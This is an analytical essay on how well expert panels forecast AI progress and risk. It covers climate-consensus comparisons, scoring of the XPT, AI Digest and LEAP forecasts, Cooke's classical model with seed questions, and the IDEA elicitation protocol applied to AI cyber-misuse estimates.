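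The writers don't give their own probability for a plateau, an acceleration or a loss of control, so it is hard to say what the 2026 statement about progress rules out. Suppose AI systems can now complete tasks that take a person ten hours. If they plateau, the task length in 2030 might be 15 hours. If it doubles every six months for four years, it will be 2,560 hours, and an acceleration would take it higher. The top of the old climate range was three times the bottom, but even the middle case here is about 170 times the lowest. Only a decline would be clearly outside the 2026 range, and hardly anyone expects one.

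The statement contradicts people who are sure of one outcome. A minister can't cite the report to support a plan that assumes AI has peaked or that runaway progress is certain. This is useful, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on preparing for each case. The statement also can't be scored against events, because it allows both for AI stalling in 2027 and for AI taking over most AI research.

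van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010), in *Beyond consensus*, discuss this trade-off in climate policy. They argue that panels which seek consensus drift towards earlier positions and give too little attention to dissent, while advisers who stress how much is unknown can make people forget what experts agree on. The AI report is closer to the second approach, at least on the pace of progress. Its readers learn that experts disagree, but not whether the split is even or ninety to ten.

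*Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) explains that observers of the IPCC have long disputed whether its consensus is a lowest common denominator or covers the full range of expert opinion. A statement that AI progress might stop, continue or accelerate can be both, because everyone can sign a statement that includes their own view.

The wording of the AI reports could also stay the same through large changes in the writers' beliefs, much as the climate reports kept the same numbers while the meaning of those numbers changed. If the writers' average probability of a sharp acceleration had risen from 10% in 2024 to 40% in 2026, they could have published much the same sentence both times. Nobody outside the group can check whether this happened, so the similar wording is poor evidence that expert opinion held steady.

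De Pryck and Hulme describe two remedies that critics have proposed for the IPCC, and both would suit the AI report. The organisers could collect each expert's judgement separately and publish the spread, or they could encourage minority reports, which the IPCC allows for its summaries but rarely receives. The first would be straightforward. Each writer could give probabilities for the three outcomes, each measurably defined, and the report could include all the answers. The AI report's writers may have more freedom to do this because they have the final say over its content, whereas scientists and governments agree the IPCC's summaries line by line.

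### Where the comparison breaks down

AI forecasters can't simply copy the method that narrowed the climate range. Climate sensitivity is a physical quantity that stays roughly fixed while scientists study it, although Knutti and Hegerl note that it may vary with the state of the climate and that researchers use the name for several slightly different quantities. The date of AGI depends on investment, regulation and other choices people haven't made yet, and a forecast can influence those choices. Some of the uncertainty would remain even if researchers understood today's AI systems perfectly.

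AI forecasters also lack separate lines of evidence as good as those for S. Evidence from cloud physics, thermometers and ice-age climates can be wrong for different reasons, and one equation connects it all to S. AI forecasters have surveys, trends in test results, and models based on computing power. No accepted theory connects these to a date, and they overlap because the experts who answer surveys have seen the trends. Combining them as if they were independent would give a range that is too narrow.

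De Pryck and Hulme cite the philosopher Boaz Miller, who suggests that agreement is a sign of knowledge only if the experts share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence point the same way, and the experts come from diverse backgrounds. An AI panel can recruit a diverse group but is much further from meeting the other two conditions, since XPT's participants could not agree on whether recent trends or the longer history of AI was the better guide.

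AI forecasters have the advantage of getting feedback sooner. Each year without AGI counts against forecasts that it would have arrived by then, and many narrower predictions can be checked within months. Climate panels could defend an unchanged range for decades without observations settling the question, but an AI panel that repeats its dates has to explain how it interpreted the years in between.

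## Forecasts checked against what happened

Many of the narrower predictions AI panels have made since 2022 can now be checked. Most are probabilities or ranges, which are rarely simply right or wrong, so checking them requires a scoring method.

### Scoring a range

The simplest test of a set of ranges is coverage, the share that contain the actual outcome. About half of a calibrated forecaster's 50% credible intervals will contain the true value. Suppose Ben from the toy panel gives such intervals for 20 unrelated questions. If he is perfectly calibrated, his intervals should contain about 10 of the answers, but the total has a 96% chance of falling anywhere from 6 to 14, so a useful test needs many questions. Ben could also score about 50% without being informative, by giving intervals too wide to miss on half of the questions and absurdly narrow ones on the rest.

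Scoring rules that reward both honesty and knowledge avoid this problem. For yes/no questions, forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't,

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster who says 30% every morning averages 0.21. The one who checks the wind and says 10% or 50% averages 0.17. Both are calibrated, but the second scores better because they know more. The average of their two forecasts isn't calibrated, yet it scores 0.18, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.21.

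For quantities, an organiser can score each percentile separately. If a forecaster names q as the value that the outcome y has a probability τ of falling below, the quantile score is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

Suppose two people each forecast three percentiles for an AI system's score on a coding test. The table shows the sum of each person's quantile scores under two possible results. Lower totals are again better.

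| Forecaster | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Total if the result is 14% | Total if the result is 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 10% | 14% | 20% | 2.5 | 25 |
| Wide range | 10% | 20% | 40% | 10.5 | 14 |

The narrow range scores much better if the result falls where the forecaster expected and much worse if it doesn't. This rule penalizes widening a range to be safe, so a forecaster's best policy is to state their real percentiles.

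None of this works for the interquartile range of experts' medians, because nobody has claimed that it has a 50% chance of containing the truth. If a hundred perfectly calibrated experts forecast a date and their errors are independent, their medians will scatter around the true date, and the middle half of them will nearly always contain it. If the experts all rely on the same evidence, they will all give the same median, so the range will have no width and will nearly always miss the true date. Coverage can therefore be close to 100% or close to 0% even when every expert is perfectly calibrated, so there is no correct rate to compare it with. LEAP's usual range, from the median 25th percentile to the median 75th, can at least be scored as though one forecaster had given it.

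### The first 38 XPT results

XPT has the longest record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarised how accurate the 2022 forecasts were on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Institute counts 172 questions in all, presumably because many of the tournament's 59 questions asked about several dates.

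Progress in AI surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
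| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. Milestones that arrive early resolve first, so the Olympiad result is somewhat biased towards showing underestimation.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Worse forecasts on climate technology partly offset the experts' lead on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines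 that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

In both fields, the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. We would see the same pattern if specialists tend to expect a lot of change in their own field, so the AI experts' better record is not clear evidence that they understood something the superforecasters had missed.

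The participants beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2017 report on the first ESPAI survey, had raised this possibility, citing a long study of political forecasts in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation. It also gives two reasons for optimism about AI forecasts: technical progress is often regular, and averaging many people's answers improves accuracy.

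XPT supports the second reason. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done worse than the participants on the AI tests, because the participants expected some improvement, though less than occurred.

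### Accuracy and views on long-term risk

The Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on these questions therefore supports neither the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk nor the worried experts' high ones.

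The result is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. A person's score on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill, and luck hides real correlations. The expected size of the observed correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting skill)

If a fifth of the variance came from skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13. With 169 participants, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the study would often fail to detect a correlation that small.

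The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will make the scores more reliable. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasters who expected more

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a group with very different expectations. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people took part. Half expected HLMI, as ESPAI defines it, by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of it having extremely bad effects above 10%.

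The forecasters' median predictions for five benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) were mostly close to the actual results. The starting scores in this table include results from OpenAI's o3 model. The last column is the rise the median forecaster expected divided by the rise that occurred.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of the rise forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
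| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

This is a better record than XPT's on AI, but the task was easier. The AI Digest's readers forecast one year ahead from the end of 2024, while XPT's participants forecast two to three years ahead, before ChatGPT was released. Readers who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference wasn't significant.

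The readers did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based partly on data from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. With the same 3.4-fold growth from that figure, their forecast would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated number may explain two fifths of the shortfall. The rest arose because they underestimated how fast revenue would grow. The readers also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

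Forecasters answered three other questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of this for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time. These were partly forecasts of a company's decisions, and some respondents thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk.

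*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year, predicted faster progress than occurred, whereas most forecasters have erred by predicting slower progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. This estimate depended on how they combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

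*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He says his own forecasts were also too slow. The ranking fits the other evidence, but when progress is fast, the people who expect the most will usually rank well, whether or not they had good reasons.

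### LEAP's early results

LEAP's members made their first forecasts in 2025, so few have resolved. The clearest miss so far concerns LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The question is about the best score, so the result cannot fall below that. The Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

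A reader's comment on the Institute's post makes the jump look smaller. The relevant test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the Institute asked the question, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, luck matters a lot. A system that could solve 20% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in six. The forecast was still far too low, since members were predicting the best score of any system and should have allowed for a lucky run. But we can infer less from the miss about AI's underlying ability than a move from 14% to 33% suggests.

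Forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, so some of the panel did anticipate rapid progress.

The May 2026 result for METR's time horizon at 80% reliability was 18 minutes below the median expert's forecast for the end of the year, so that forecast looks likely to be too low. Even if the horizon doubled just once a year, it would close that gap in about seven weeks.

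Members' longer-range forecasts imply a marked slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would reach eight hours at the same reliability, and the median expert gave an even chance by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the experts' two medians imply a doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' median for eight hours was 2028. It should soon be clear which group was closer.

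### Abilities that may already exist

ESPAI seems to offer a much longer record, since the 2016 respondents expected AI to reach many of the survey's milestones within ten years. The 2017 report on that survey suggested that these forecasts would test how reliable individual experts are. In the one clear case described earlier, AI mastered the Atari games years before the forecast date.

Grace and colleagues asked again about all 18 of the 2016 tasks and found that 15 of the predicted dates had moved later by 2023. These shifts don't show that the milestones arrived late, because respondents can't name a date in the past. Suppose the 2016 group expected some task by 2021 and a laboratory managed it in 2019. The organisers repeated the questions whether or not they thought AI had already done the task, so the 2023 forecast would have to be at least two years later than the original, even though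 the milestone came early. Checking the forecasts therefore still requires a record of what AI had achieved by each year.

The dates from later surveys are more informative for occupations, because nobody thinks AI had already automated them all. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 group for automating surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople, and an earlier date for automating AI researchers. They evidently thought the 2016 dates for the first three were too early, but this only compares opinions and doesn't test them against an outcome.

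The forecasts are also hard to score because a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, even if none chooses to. A successful demonstration before the forecast date proves that the forecast was too late, but if the date passes without one, it may only be that nobody tried. Scoring the milestones from public demonstrations could therefore make the experts look too optimistic about the speed of AI progress when they were not.

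Sometimes forecasters put an ability in the future because they don't know what current systems can do. In one study, superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much language models could help people with biological work, and an ability they expected later had apparently already been reached. The study appears to be *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, which the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2025. Epoch AI connects this finding with the AI Digest survey, in which many respondents doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help in creating biological threats. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet that standard by the end of 2025.

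When forecasts are wrong because the experts' starting point is out of date, the remedy is to show them recent test results, since better reasoning about trends won't help. Their risk estimates may also need to be read differently. If they say that a danger will increase once AI gains some ability, and AI already has it, their estimate for the later period should apply today.

### Many misses, few surprises

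Most of these errors point the same way, but they aren't independent, because when AI systems improve faster than expected, their scores rise on most tests together. Epoch AI notes that the five benchmarks in its analysis are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. If so, a forecaster who misjudged that ability would be wrong on all five.

The formula that showed how little a panel gains from experts with shared errors applies to questions too. If n questions have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information about a forecaster's average error as

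n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent questions. For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. A thousand such questions would still be worth only two. Missing on all 20 would be about as surprising as missing on two unrelated questions, and someone with perfectly calibrated 50% intervals does that one time in four.

At the same correlation, the four AI outcomes from XPT would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent questions. All 38 of its questions would be equivalent to about eight independent ones if their average correlation were 0.1, which may be more realistic for a set that also covers weapons and energy. These correlations are guesses, since estimating them takes forecasts from several separate periods. Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their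 errors.

The studies also overlap. XPT's last year, the AI Digest survey, LEAP's first waves and Todd's comparison all include parts of the same rapid advance in 2025 and 2026. It is fair to count these four as about two separate confirmations that forecasters are too cautious, one for the years after ChatGPT's release and one for the most recent period. This is enough to expect that a panel's median for a benchmark will probably be too low next time, but not enough to say by how much. Moving every forecast earlier by a fixed number of years would be a mistake, particularly since the people who expected the fastest progress sometimes predicted it too early.

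### From test scores to growth and catastrophe

There are several steps between a benchmark result and its effect on the economy, and an error at the first step may shrink or grow at later ones. Benchmark tasks need answers that a computer can check, so they tend to be tidier than ordinary work. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks give clear feedback and seldom require doing several things at once, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend implies. He finds that the gap is widening, as the length of task that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI grew slowly between June and October 2026.

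If Naam is right, forecasters who underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks may have been about right, or even too optimistic, about its performance on the work that matters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues that models are becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines. Revenue is the main evidence against this, since even the optimistic readers of the AI Digest expected only half of what the companies earned. Both observations can be true, because customers will pay for a tool that does many short tasks well. $30 billion a year is roughly a thousandth of US economic output, so forecasters can be wrong about AI companies' revenue by a factor of two without being far wrong about economic growth.

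An error in forecasting benchmarks may also matter little to a growth forecast, since the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave growth forecasts that barely depend on how likely they think rapid AI progress is. If those forecasts turn out badly wrong, the economists will probably have misjudged the effect of capable AI on the economy, which no benchmark measures.

For catastrophe, the effect of a benchmark error depends on the person. A forecaster's overall risk is

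P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | rapid) × P(rapid) + P(catastrophe | slower) × P(slower)

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. Her overall risk estimate is 1.4%. If surprising test results persuade her to raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, her estimate almost doubles, to 2.75%. A sceptic who makes the same revision but puts the risk at 0.2% with rapid progress and 0.1% without it goes only from 0.12% to 0.15%. This may partly explain why accuracy in XPT had no clear connection with views on risk. In its ninth LEAP wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of harm under specific scenarios for AI progress, which should let others work out how much each member's risk estimate depends on the progress they expect.

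The conditional risks are nearly impossible to check against events. If one forecaster sees a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and another sees 1%, they give a decade without catastrophe a 99% and a 90% chance respectively. Such a decade would therefore favour the first forecaster by odds of only 1.1 to one.

A good forecasting record on other subjects is only limited evidence of skill at forecasting AI risk. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* stresses that tournament questions are narrow and well defined, such as whether a country will enter a recession next year, and that organisers identify superforecasters by their accuracy on such questions. That skill might carry over to the messier question of whether AI will cause a disaster, but nobody has shown that it does. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of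 about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, so good average calibration can hide poor calibration on important subjects.

Panels could get closer to the outcomes people care about by forecasting more of the intermediate steps, such as how much work companies hand to AI, how wages change in the affected jobs, and how often AI systems cause serious accidents. Epoch AI suspects that the AI Digest's readers did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer, and it recommends collecting more. The answers to these questions would also be less correlated than benchmark scores, so each resolved forecast would add more to the panels' track record.

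## Testing experts on questions with known answers

A forecast of AGI in 2050 will resolve too late to help anyone choose between experts today. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, avoids the wait by using seed questions, whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts do not. The experts answer these along with the target questions, the ones the organisers care about, and those who do well on the seed questions are given more weight on the targets. Analysts have used the model in nuclear safety, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) lists volcanic hazard, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets among its typical subjects.

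### Scoring an expert

For each seed question, the expert names three values that, in the expert's view, the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is calibrated, the true answers across many questions will fall into the bins in about those proportions.

Let pₖ be the stated probability of bin k, and sₖ the share of the N true answers that fell into it. The relative information measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are:

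I(s; p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

I(s; p) is zero when s and p match exactly. The test statistic is T = 2N × I(s; p), and the calibration score C is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. So C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions with these results:

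| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Actual | s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5375 |
| Between the 5% and 50% points | 4.5 | 3 | −0.1216 |
| Between the 50% and 95% points | 4.5 | 3 | −0.1216 |
| Above the 95% point | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0693 |

The last column adds up to about 0.364, so T is about 7.3 and C is about 0.06. The score is low because four of the ten answers fell outside the expert's 90% ranges, when we would expect one.

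With ten questions, only half an answer is expected in each outer bin, which is too few for the chi-square approximation to be reliable. The approximation does little harm here, since the exact probability of a result at least this bad is also about 0.06. The larger problem is that a single answer can change the score a lot. If one of the three answers below the expert's 5% point had landed just above it, C would have been 0.31, five times as high.

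Cooke's model also rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that includes the true answer and every expert's values, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of that range covered by an expert's bin k, the expert's information score for the question is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, because those values amount to treating every number as equally likely. An expert who gives 20, 30 and 50 scores 0.86. The analyst averages these scores over the seed questions and multiplies the average by C to get the expert's weight. Experts whose C is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted forecast its best score on the seed questions.

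If our expert's average information score is 0.86, the weight is 0.06 × 0.86, or about 0.05. A colleague with 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers in the four intervals has a calibration score of 0.83. With an information score of only 0.4, the colleague still has a weight of 0.33, and in a panel of two would get about 86% of the total weight.

The calibration score, C, is a test result and not quite a measure of an expert's quality, because it depends partly on luck. With many independent seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's C is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts make independent errors, then half of the time one will score more than twice as high as the other by luck alone, and one time in ten, more than ten times as high.

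### Whether the weights help

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises two objections to the comparison. First, Cooke and Goossens scored the combined forecasts by multiplying calibration by information, which is also how they set the weights. Second, they scored the forecasts on the same seed questions they had used to calculate the weights. This gave performance weights an advantage that might disappear on new questions.

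Abigail Colson and Cooke addressed the second objection in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). In each of 33 studies, they calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest, repeating this for every way of dividing the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in a thousand. Performance weights had won in all but one study when scored on the same questions used to set them, so some of that earlier advantage came from reusing the questions.

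The first objection still applies. On the questions held back, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. They scored higher on the product of the two measures because their ranges were much narrower. Someone who mainly fears an outcome outside the range could reasonably prefer equal weights.

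Critics also doubt that a few seed questions can tell experts apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who argued that ten are too few and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. With only ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth just 70% of the time will still get nine or ten hits about 15% of the time. According to Calleo, other critics have objected that the weights depend heavily on which seed questions the organisers choose, and that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning that experts may be able to improve their scores by misstating their beliefs.

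*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's weights on AI models instead of human experts, using them to combine several models' answers to exam questions. With five seed questions per subject, the combined answers were right 85.9% of the time, compared with 86.5% under a rival weighting scheme. With fifty per subject, which few human panels would agree to answer, Cooke's weights did better than the rival scheme, by 87.4% to 86.8%.

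The studies with held-back questions are good evidence that Cooke's weights reflect some skill, despite the small samples. But the questions Colson and Cooke held back came from the same sets as the ones they used to calculate the weights. Their test shows that skill carries over to similar questions, but for AI, the seed questions may not resemble the target questions at all.

### Seed questions that share a surprise

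The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent. Organisers often choose questions about the same quantity in several regions or years, because those are the most relevant. An unexpected event can push many of the correct answers in the same direction, so a perfectly calibrated expert may get a very poor score, as Calleo puts it, "without being wrong about anything except one shared anomaly."

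Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and counted how often their scores fell below 0.05, which should happen 5% of the time. When the questions were strongly dependent, it happened 26% of the time with 30 questions and 62% with 100. Adding questions made the problem worse because the formula treats each one as independent evidence, although the same surprise affected most of them.

One remedy is to replace N in the formula with the equivalent number of independent questions. In three studies of political violence, conflict and oil markets, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If our expert's ten questions overlapped to the same degree, they would count as about six independent ones, and the calibration score would rise from 0.06 to about 0.2.

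Adding questions on the same subject helps only up to a point. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for AI benchmarks, the limit is about seven. (The limit is higher than the two questions that applied to a forecaster's average error, because sorting answers into four bins discards some of the dependence.)

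Another problem with the remedy, as Calleo points out, is that a single set of results can't fully show why an expert's estimates were wrong. If most answers fall above the expert's medians, the expert may be biased, or a one-time event may have surprised everyone. Weighting experts by performance would treat everyone who underestimated the AI benchmarks of 2023 to 2026 as having a lasting bias, and would reduce their influence on forecasts for 2050.

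### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol tries to improve the experts' answers, whereas performance weighting leaves them unchanged. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study each question and answer it alone. They then see the group's anonymous answers, discuss them with a facilitator and give a second private answer. Finally, the organisers combine the results mathematically. The discussion resembles that of a Delphi study, but it is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and nobody presses the group to agree.

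The question format is meant to reduce overconfidence. An expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident she is, as a percentage, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Analysts then widen or narrow every range to the same confidence level, usually 80%. If her best guess is 100, her lowest value is 70 and she is 60% confident in her range, the lower end moves to 100 − 30 × 80/60 = 60. Earlier experiments had found that people were less overconfident when they chose their own percentage than when the organisers set it.

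In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the whole procedure on forecasts for the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of starfish on one reef and the water temperature. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups, and 58 stayed for the second round. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the true answer 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards. The ranges stayed about the same width, so the groups seem to have improved by moving them.

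This is encouraging but weak evidence. Hemming and colleagues could check only 13 questions, so the gain amounts to one more hit per group. They also had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, and people may improve simply by thinking again.

Their results on who forecasts well are more useful for AI panels. Accuracy was not clearly related to years of experience or self-rated expertise, and the most accurate and best-calibrated participants were not among those their colleagues had recommended. Organisers of AI panels choose members largely by publications, job and reputation. If these predict forecasting skill as poorly as they did in the reef study, seed questions would help organisers identify good forecasters in a way that a CV cannot. Pooling all 58 people's answers gave no better results than a typical group of five to nine.

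In the final step, analysts often average the experts' lower values, best guesses and upper values separately. For Ana, Ben and Carla, averaging the ends of their 50% ranges gives 2047 to 2069, a much narrower range than the linear pool's 2035 to 2070. According to *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, the evidence on which method works better is mixed. Averaging the ends could undo the benefits of the protocol, because it leaves out most of the disagreement between experts.

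### From benchmark scores to cyber and biological harm

Researchers have begun to use IDEA to estimate what an AI system's test scores mean for real attacks. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They told the experts to assume that a criminal group trying to create malware for an attack on a large company had a 25% chance of succeeding without AI. They presented five tasks from Cybench, the set of hacking problems, in order of difficulty. The fastest human teams had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

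The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range is wide mainly because the experts had talked in two separate groups, which reached different conclusions. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other thought that contest problems are too tidy to be strong evidence about real malware. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers dropped two who had misunderstood what was being asked. On the fourth task, the three remaining experts in the first group ended at 55–60% and the two in the second at 33%, so the average of 48% matched none of their estimates.

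Before the discussion, the first group's answers to that task ranged from 40% to 60%. An organiser who ran only that group would have seen its answers converge and might have taken this as a sign that they were right. A seed question could have shown which group understood AI-assisted crime better. For instance, the organisers could have asked how teams with and without AI had done in a realistic hacking exercise whose results were still unpublished.

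A larger study followed in December. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each has the same basic form:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Estimates of this kind need good calibration because errors multiply. If experts overestimate each of the four factors by 50%, their estimate of the harm will be about five times too high.

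Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. The researchers gave every expert's answers equal weight, so track records didn't affect the combined result. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that they relied on IDEA's question format to reduce overconfidence.

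The researchers compared the experts with one another instead of with true answers. They checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. An outlier with a narrow range may be overconfident or may be the only one who is right. The researchers acknowledge that all the experts could be far from the truth, and they advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

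The same study used AI models in place of experts for the other eight attack models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested such panels on questions similar to seed questions. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the missing figure. The best-known models were off by about five percentage points on average. The panelists' plausible ranges contained the true figure in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

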